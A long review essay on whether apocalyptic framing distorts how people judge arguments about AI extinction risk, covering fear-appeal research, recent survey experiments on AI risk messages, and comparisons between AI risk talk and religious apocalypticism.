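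Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. In a version that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal is almost sure that this is a lie, but however small a probability he names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. If Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, he will have to give his wallet to anyone who promises him enough in return.

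Critics say the AI risk argument works the same way, with the size of the stake making up for a lack of evidence. The usual reply, which Yudkowsky has also made, is that Pascal's wager fails because of its tiny probability, not its large stake. Those who warn about AI have much higher probabilities in mind than one in a billion. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century from all causes. At probabilities this high, the argument does not need to count future generations. A policy that cut the chance of everyone dying from 5% to 4% would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive.

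This is a good reply if the probability is based on evidence. A mugger can say "5%" just as easily as "one in a billion", and people who have made extinction risk their career probably tended to take it seriously beforehand. The reply therefore depends on the evidence for the five premises, especially the last, that people might lose control and not regain it.

Even if the risk is large, one person's influence on it may be tiny. A government that could reduce the risk by a percentage point is not in the position of the victim in Pascal's mugging, who is asked to act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Someone who gives up a career because it might reduce the risk by one in a trillion is closer to that position, although so is anyone who votes in a large election.

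### How fear affects persuasion

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat they face. Psychologists have long worried that too much fear makes such messages fail. In a 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, a very frightening talk on dental hygiene led people to avoid the subject afterwards. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified, which include not paying attention, playing down the threat, and becoming hostile to the speaker and rejecting the arguments.

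Other early results were mixed. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray, which could have shown whether they were already ill, but they cut down on smoking more than the others did.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a less frightening message or none. This puts the average person who received a fear appeal ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

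*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute over this favourable verdict, in which some researchers argue that fear works only in very rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites a study in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The effects may also fade before people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not lead more people to get a tetanus vaccination.

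Frightening messages are much more persuasive when people feel they can do something about the threat, a feeling called efficacy. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the effect of these messages was about 0.43 when they told people how to protect themselves and 0.21 when they did not. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on building support for childhood vaccination, warns that fear may be more likely to backfire when people think they cannot follow the advice.

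This is a problem for anyone warning the public about AI, because people can't protect themselves from the risk as they can from a disease by getting vaccinated. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, Americans rated governments at 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens at 3.0. A warning about AI that offers no course of action should therefore persuade fewer people than a typical health message, though experiments that use AI messages are a better test.

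### Does fear bias the weighing of reasons?

Studies of whether fear persuades people do not show whether it makes them judge arguments badly. Enny Das, John de Wit and Wolfgang Stroebe examined this in three experiments, published in 2003, that varied how vulnerable people felt to a health threat and how strong the arguments were for a recommended precaution. If fear made people think more carefully, the strength of the arguments should have mattered more to those who felt vulnerable. Instead, those people viewed the recommendation more favourably and were more inclined to follow it, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

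On their account, fear first makes people too critical of the warning, because they look for reasons to think the threat is exaggerated. If that fails, they want the precaution to work, so they look for reasons to believe it will and become too uncritical of it.

This looks more like a lower threshold for accepting a remedy than a loss of the ability to tell good arguments from bad. A lower threshold can be sensible, because a person in greater danger has more reason to take a precaution even on weak evidence. The favourable thoughts about the remedy are harder to defend, since being vulnerable to an illness does not make a treatment more effective.

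People disagree about the remedy for AI risk as well as the danger. Some want to pause development, others want international limits, and others want a careful company to stay ahead of careless ones. A frightened listener might accept whichever remedy came with the warning, without asking whether it would work. This is a guess based on experiments on health advice, where people could take the precaution themselves. Still, it suggests that listeners should examine the remedy separately from the danger, especially if the speaker would benefit from the remedy.

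### Dire messages and belief in a just world

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a more specific reason why frightening messages might fail. Many people believe that the world is basically just and people mostly get what they deserve. A catastrophe that would kill innocent children contradicts this belief, so they may protect the belief by denying the catastrophe.

In the first of two experiments published in 2011, Feinberg and Willer had 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made those who strongly believed in a just world more sceptical about global warming. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about the climate. Those given the "just" sentences were then more sceptical than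 the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Both experiments were small, and an experiment with 45 people can reliably detect only a large effect. The two articles in the first experiment also differed in more than tone, because only one offered solutions. The students might have reacted to the lack of solutions rather than to the horror of the prediction. To rule this out, researchers would need to test a dire article that included the same solutions.

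A far larger study, which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported in 2024, had different results. It tested eleven climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message designed to cause negative emotions. It increased sharing of climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. None of the interventions changed beliefs much. The most effective, which made climate change feel closer, strengthened belief by 2.3%.

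So the doom message increased information sharing much more than the interventions changed people's minds. This fits Levy's suggestion that apocalyptic stories circulate more widely than their evidence deserves. A campaigner who counts shares could therefore badly overestimate how many people a message has convinced. The study does not refute Feinberg and Willer, because a minority may have become more sceptical without this showing in the average. But it gives little reason to expect that dire warnings about AI will usually reduce belief in the danger.

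### Reminders of death

Some psychologists would expect people to resist warnings of extinction because the warnings remind them that they will die. According to *terror management theory*, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people control their fear of death by identifying with a culture that will outlast them. A reminder of death should make them defend that culture more fiercely. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

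For years the theory seemed to have strong support. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect. But if journals mostly publish successful experiments, an average of published results will be too high. The Many Labs 4 project repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 participants after exclusions, and found no effect, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders replied that the effect reappeared when they strictly applied the project's own rules on sample size, but the replicators disputed this.

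Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict how people will respond to warnings about AI. People whose culture values technological progress might reject the warning to defend that culture, while people who already distrust technology companies might embrace it for the same reason. The theory could explain either reaction after the fact. Critics have very little evidence for claiming that fear of death makes the public ignore AI risk, or that it makes researchers believe in it.

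### Promises of abundance and immortality

Optimists also say that AI will change everything. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and others hope that it will end ageing. Many people probably find these outcomes easier to picture than extinction, because they can imagine a sick parent getting well.

Hope can make people neglect probabilities, as fear does. Sunstein quotes a man who knew his chance of winning a lottery was one in 76 million but said, "It's just a number. I'll win." Loewenstein and colleagues report another experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which the prize was either $500 off a student's tuition or a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome. Students were less sensitive to the probability of winning when the prize was the trip.

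Promises can also make a technology seem safer. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* replicated a finding that when people learn a technology has greater benefits, they tend to judge its risks to be lower. But an AI able to cure most diseases would probably also be able to do a great deal of harm, so news that it is good at biology ought to make listeners take both possibilities more seriously.

Extinction is a greater loss if the future would have been better, so a hopeful picture of the future does not always make people less cautious. In Schubert and colleagues' experiments, more people found extinction uniquely bad when told that survival would lead to a utopia than in any other version of the question.

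The promise of immortality can also be used for Pascal's mugging. An optimist can argue that a medical utopia is worth so much that any delay is unacceptable, however unlikely AI is to bring it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI were certain to abolish death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the people now alive. On this crude count, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If there were only a 10% chance that AI would abolish death, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because they would lose almost nothing if the cures came a year later but would never live if humanity died out. So an optimist who objects that millions would die during a delay must also estimate how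 likely the cures are and how much safer the delay would make AI.

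## Surveys and experiments on how people receive AI risk messages

Much of what psychologists know about frightening messages comes from research on health and climate change. In the past few years researchers have also tested messages about AI, but few asked whether apocalyptic framing distorts judgement. Most wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems, or which warnings win the most support. Their results are still relevant to framing, but a fearful article usually differs from a calm one in its facts as well as its tone, so the meaning of each result depends on exactly what the experiment changed.

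### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact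 would be.

The catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

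The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that they distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This effect narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. In that experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

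*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts that this result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens in institutions. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between two concerns that a newspaper reader can hold at once.

Hoes and Gilardi also kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the subject and not the writing. That suited their purpose, but it means they measured how people respond to news of different risks rather than to more apocalyptic news of the same risk.

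### Fearful articles and vivid stories

A master's student at Oxford came closer to testing tone in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and a control group read none. All three articles described AI as advancing rapidly and said it could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

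The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article (roughly 27 of about 300 people) gave existential risk the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group (roughly 6 of about 300). The lowest rating was a third as common among readers of the fearful article as in the control group, so there is no sign that many of them reacted to the fear by dismissing the danger.

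Readers also found the fearful article less credible. People who felt more fear rated the risk higher, as did people who found their article more credible. The fearful article therefore raised ratings by frightening people and lowered them by losing some of their trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra fear adds 0.8 points to the average rating and the lost credibility subtracts 0.3. An experimenter would see a rise of 0.5 and might conclude that the fearful tone had no drawback. In a more suspicious audience, the lost credibility might subtract 0.9, and the same article would lower the average by 0.1. If the article did not frighten a reader at all, the lost credibility would only lower that reader's rating.

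This explanation is less certain than the ratings, because the student randomly assigned people to articles but could not randomly assign fear or trust. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably feel more fear and find a warning more credible. The articles also differed in content, and a reader who learns that people are making progress on safeguards has a good reason to lower their estimate of the risk, whatever the tone.

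All three articles increased support for federal regulation of AI, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation slightly more, found their article more credible, and had more confidence that regulation would work. This fits the finding from health research that frightening messages persuade better when they offer a remedy. However, the fearful article was the most persuasive in favor of a six-month pause in some AI development. The student admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses, so these details need replication.

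Another experiment, which began as an honours thesis, compared stories about single victims with statistics. The researchers wrote two versions of a short story about each of four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version followed a victim, and the other used figures to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story each and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

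Every story increased concern, and those with an individual victim increased it more, though only by 0.06 points. People also found these stories more vivid, which accounted for about 0.04 points of the difference. The researchers' text and regression coefficients support both findings, although one caption in their online summary mistakenly describes the individual stories as less vivid.

Readers of the statistical version ended up slightly less concerned than those who read about one person, even though they learned how many people a problem affected, which on the whole should matter more than one person's misfortune. This suggests that a vivid description can influence people more than information about scale does. However, none of the four stories was about losing control of AI, and nobody can yet tell a true story about a victim of that.

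### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Writers often describe AI in human terms, such as by saying that a system thinks or decides. Critics worry that this makes machines sound more capable or menacing than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by editing published articles into two versions, one with human-like language and one without. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models, and others about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube.

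Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans online and excluded those who did badly on a reading test, which left 815. Of these, 718 read one of the edited packets. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

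Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses, in this case that human-like wording changes people's answers and that it doesn't. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. This is evidence that any immediate effect is small, whereas an ordinary significance test could only have failed to find an effect.

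The experiment did not fully separate wording from content. The human-like version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other version said that companies use them to make predictions. Mentioning companies adds an actor, which could reasonably affect whom readers blame for a harm. But the two versions produced much the same answers, so this flaw barely weakens the main result.

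The other 97 participants read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet, which contained unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and large-scale harms from AI. One compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action "with the clock ticking", so this packet did contain apocalyptic framing. The researchers used it to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

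After reading the packet, people thought AI was worse for society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The data were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about losing control of AI, the result that matters most for the AI risk argument.

These figures show that answers changed, but they don't show why, because the packet contained frightening facts and arguments as well as frightening language, and nobody read the same material in a calmer version. For safety testing, part of the change may also come from the questions. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. They asked the question about society in the same words both times, which makes that result more trustworthy.

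The Doomsday readers also used slightly more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

The researchers conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. That seems right for language that describes AI in human terms, at least over a single session. It would be a mistake to apply the conclusion to apocalyptic language, because a sentence can say that a machine "thinks" without suggesting that the world is about to end.

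### Good arguments, bad arguments and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked roughly 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Participants then read one argument for AI risk, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Grace and Young call this a "small and scrappy poll" without careful error checking, but they included a deliberately bad argument, which most researchers leave out.

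The poll presented one of its eleven arguments, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. The estimates therefore separated it from the real arguments somewhat better than the ratings did.

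This result is the closest that research on AI messages has come to measuring whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and it is not encouraging. But AI probably will contribute a great deal to music production, and some participants may have rated whether that claim was true without considering whether it showed any danger. Grace and Young would have needed to test several bad arguments, including some with false premises, to distinguish this explanation from a failure to recognize bad arguments.

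The real arguments had little effect either. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Before reading anything, people had given substantially lower estimates when choosing from ranges than when using other formats.

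Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. In the first, smaller poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. One reader suggested following every objection with a response, which might push estimates back up. Scott Alexander has described a similar experience with pseudohistory, in which he found the original claims convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. The results of an experiment that presents only one side may therefore depend more on the order in which people hear arguments than on how strong the arguments are.

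The most successful arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. One was the argument from "catastrophic tools", given in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, that some technologies would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or a second species were less successful, and an appeal to expert opinion was the least successful. A reader pointed out that this appeal gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The average participant had started at 24%, so some people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

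Specialists' views have been just as hard to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about AI risk. Most then read one of four passages: a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a sober excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning by Bill Joy that deals mainly with technologies other than AI, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

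Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. One respondent complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to the way it extended trends on a graph. That objection concerns the inference and would apply equally to a calm version.

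Only 87 people completed the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing the final ratings of two groups this small would usually miss any difference below about 0.85 standard deviations, and the average effect in the large meta-analysis of fear appeals was 0.29. Field measured each person's views before and after the reading, which makes smaller effects easier to detect, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate one. Passages with quite different arguments also produced similar results, so the experiment gives no particular reason to think that tone is unimportant.

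### An audience at Harvard

People who choose to hear a warning about AI may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to read one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which has the overtly apocalyptic title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, before taking questions.

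About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. These respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, one step on a scale of seven ranges. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 gave the same answer both times.

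How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who use evidence well would produce roughly this pattern, since someone who has already heard an argument and allowed for it should not change their mind on hearing it again. But newcomers who simply believe whatever they last heard would produce it too, and the newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

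The surveys had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the arguments, the speaker's manner or the social pressure of sitting in that audience. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the observed balance of upward and downward moves with an even split. This is strong evidence that estimates rose, but not evidence of why. One of the two was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

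Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was unusually high at 50%, compared with 11% in Grace and Young's polls and 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with this title, so the survey left out anyone the title put off.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each person saw a typical message three or four times, always alongside different messages.

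Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These results fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms, and the survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which people gave extinction a low priority.

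A forced choice of this kind measures people's preferences among messages rather than their beliefs. Someone might accept that AI could end human control and still say that a message about their job would be more likely to make them sign a petition. The lowest-ranked message might also have persuaded many people if they had seen it alone. So the result helps a campaigner choose a slogan, but it does not show that people judge arguments about existential risk unfairly.

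Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly with terror management theory, whose findings have not replicated well. A simpler explanation is that many people have jobs, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

They also conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, such as stating a risk or telling a story, which would suggest that content matters more than framing. But they had only three messages per theme, and one of their results suggests the opposite. A single first-person line about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme did neither well nor badly.

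The researchers work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which message works. But the Seismic Foundation's earlier polling had already led them to favour messages about jobs and children, so an independent team should repeat the test with its own messages.

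### People who already expect the end of the world

Many people who hear warnings about AI already have views about how the world will end. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans. Nearly a third of those in the main survey believed the world would end in their lifetime.

The researchers recruited people from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious, so the overall figure depends partly on how many people they recruited from each. But it is similar to the results of national polls, which have found that 29% to 39% of Americans believe they are living in the end times, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

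People meant different things by "the end of the world". In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some meant human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some its transformation into a utopia. Those who expected a utopia would count as millenarian believers, but someone who expects a comet to destroy the planet need not believe that anything will follow.

Earlier research had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues measured five separate dimensions:

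- *closeness*: how soon the end will come;
- *human cause*: whether people will bring it about;
- *divine cause*: whether God or another supernatural force will;
- *personal control*: how much influence the believer has over it;
- *emotional valence*: whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

Each participant then read about one category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a tenth of the country's GDP on it, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

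Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was close saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw greater risks. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a news release from Billet's former department, UBC Psychology, adds that they supported more extreme action. Believers in a divine cause were less likely to support such action. StudyFinds reports that people with a greater sense of personal control were more willing both to tolerate risk and to take drastic measures.

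People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they also supported more extreme action against it, such as martial law and revolution. The second result puzzled the researchers, and it held after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible reason is that these measures would themselves be upheavals, and may appeal to people who would welcome an end to the present order.

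According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Those shares are substantial for a survey of this kind, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

The survey cannot show that apocalyptic beliefs make people overestimate dangers such as AI, because the researchers observed people's beliefs and did not change them. The judgement about risk may come first. For example, someone may study nuclear weapons, decide that the risk of war is high, and conclude that the world could end soon. The two answers also overlap in meaning, since a person who expects human technology to end the world can hardly call dangerous technology a minor problem. Some third factor might produce both beliefs, although the results held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism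 and political conservatism.

Even a causal link would be bias only if the beliefs made people's estimates less accurate, and nobody knows the right estimates. The survey also provides little evidence about AI in particular. With five categories, only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, and that category included disinformation as well as AI. The contrast between human and divine causes is more useful to people who write about AI risk. Someone who hears a warning as a prophecy of the end is likely to take it as a reason to act if they think people will cause the end, but not if they think God will.

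### What the studies varied

None of these researchers presented strong and weak arguments in both apocalyptic and plain wording, and recent preprints don't seem to include such an experiment either. Without one, nobody can say whether apocalyptic framing changes how strong an argument about AI must be before people accept it, how well they tell good arguments from bad ones, or both.

The closest evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that gave them reasons to doubt it. The researchers varied the AI's manner and its use of evidence separately. In the ordinary version, the AI tried to persuade people with facts. When it offered facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief in the theory fell by an average of 11.6 points, about as much as with the ordinary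 version. Halving the length of the AI's replies, or warning people that it would try to persuade them, made no clear difference either. The conversations were clearly less effective only when the researchers removed the facts and reasoned arguments.

That result gives some hope that an argument's content matters more than its delivery. But the AI was talking people out of a belief, in a conversation where it could answer their objections, and no version of it used apocalyptic language. It was also arguing for something true, so the experiment did not test whether people would have resisted an equally fluent case for something false.

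| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Main obstacle to isolating apocalyptic framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Subject of the headlines | Style stayed the same |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Facts changed along with tone |
| Stories about victims | 1,794 | One victim or statistics | Information about scale also changed |
| Hou and colleagues, edited packets | 718 | Human-like or neutral wording | Neither wording was apocalyptic |
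| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | Nothing; one packet, before and after | No calmer version to compare |
| AI Impacts | About 570 | Which argument people read | Only one deliberately bad argument, and no dramatic versions |
| Field | 111 | Four published passages | Content and style changed together |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Nothing; one event, before and after | No control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Theme and tactic of 18 messages | Measured preference, not belief |
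| Billet and colleagues | 1,409 | Category of risk | Observed apocalyptic beliefs without changing them |

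## The comparison with religion and the label "doomsday cult"

Researchers can change one feature of a warning at a time, but outside the laboratory people often recognise the whole pattern and decide that it sounds like religion. Scholars of religion have described this resemblance in some detail, and critics of the AI risk argument have used it to accuse the argument's proponents of belonging to a doomsday cult. That accusation could be unfair even if the resemblance is real.

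### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The ancient writers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found counterparts to all of this in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The human body frustrated them because it learns slowly and dies. They looked forward to a virtual world where people who had copied their minds into machines would think far better than before and would be immortal because they could keep making copies. Moravec imagined this new form of life spreading across the universe as a "Mind Fire".

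Moravec and Kurzweil could not rely on God to bring about the new world. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* quotes Geraci, who writes that such authors turn to evolution as "a transcendent guarantee" of it.

The parallel with religion is close, but it mainly concerns hope. The AI risk argument includes no promise of heaven or new bodies, and its conclusion is only that permanent loss of control is a real possibility. Kurzweil accepted that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity but was still enthusiastic about building them. A critic who cites Geraci against people who fear AI is therefore applying a finding about people who were eager for it.

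Some people have belonged to both groups. Sigal Samuel reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, a 2025 Vox review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence before he began warning against it. He still thinks humanity will need superintelligence to settle elsewhere before the sun dies. A reviewer in Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, writes that Yudkowsky and Soares play down their transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The reviewer suggests that they do so to build a broader coalition.

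Readers may reasonably want to know this about the authors. The reviewer in Arc strongly disagrees with their transhumanism but still thinks it would be unwise to dismiss them. These views are consistent, because none of the five premises depends on wanting to live for ever or colonise the galaxy.

### Fatalists, messiahs and people who hope to prevent the end

Apocalyptic speakers usually offer reasons, and the communication scholar Stephen O'Leary studied their arguments. In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), he found that they keep returning to time, evil and authority. They explain why God permits evil by promising that he will soon end it, and they cite an authority for the promise. William Miller, a self-taught Bible student in nineteenth-century America, took 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel to mean years, counted them from 457 BC and arrived at 1843. His readers could check the arithmetic,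 but they had to take on trust that the text was about their own time and that a day meant a year.

The AI risk argument makes a similar claim about time, but it treats evil differently. O'Leary distinguished a tragic version of the apocalypse, in which evil is guilt and ends only when the guilty are destroyed, from a comic version, in which evil is error and people may still correct it. The AI risk argument is comic in this sense, because the danger it describes comes from faulty methods and competition, and the ending is still open. Its authorities are researchers and company insiders. Most listeners cannot test whether present methods give AI the intended aims, so they have to trust somebody, as Miller's readers did, though in this case other researchers can run the tests.

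The sociologist James Hughes was more interested in the mistakes that accompany such beliefs. He begins *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), with a disagreement among Christians about the thousand years of perfection. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns, and generally think nobody can influence the timing. Amillennialists think the promised age has already begun, for instance in the Church. Postmillennialists think people must first build a righteous society, a belief that inspired some campaigners against slavery.

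Hughes finds all these positions among Marxists too. Some waited for capitalism to destroy itself, some foreign communists saw Stalin's Soviet Union as a paradise, and Leninists thought history needed a push from a revolutionary party.

The table gives the four errors that Hughes warns against, with an example of how each might sound in the debate about AI.

| Tendency | Belief | Error | Possible AI example |
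|---|---|---|---|
| Utopian | History is heading for a wonderful outcome | Too much optimism | "AI is bound to bring abundance" |
| Apocalyptic | History is heading for a cataclysm | Too much pessimism | "Extinction is practically certain" |
| Fatalist | Human action cannot change the outcome | Passivity | "Nobody can stop AI, so why try?" |
| Messianic | One person, group or project has a unique part to play | Too much faith in the chosen few | "We must build it first, because others would be careless" |

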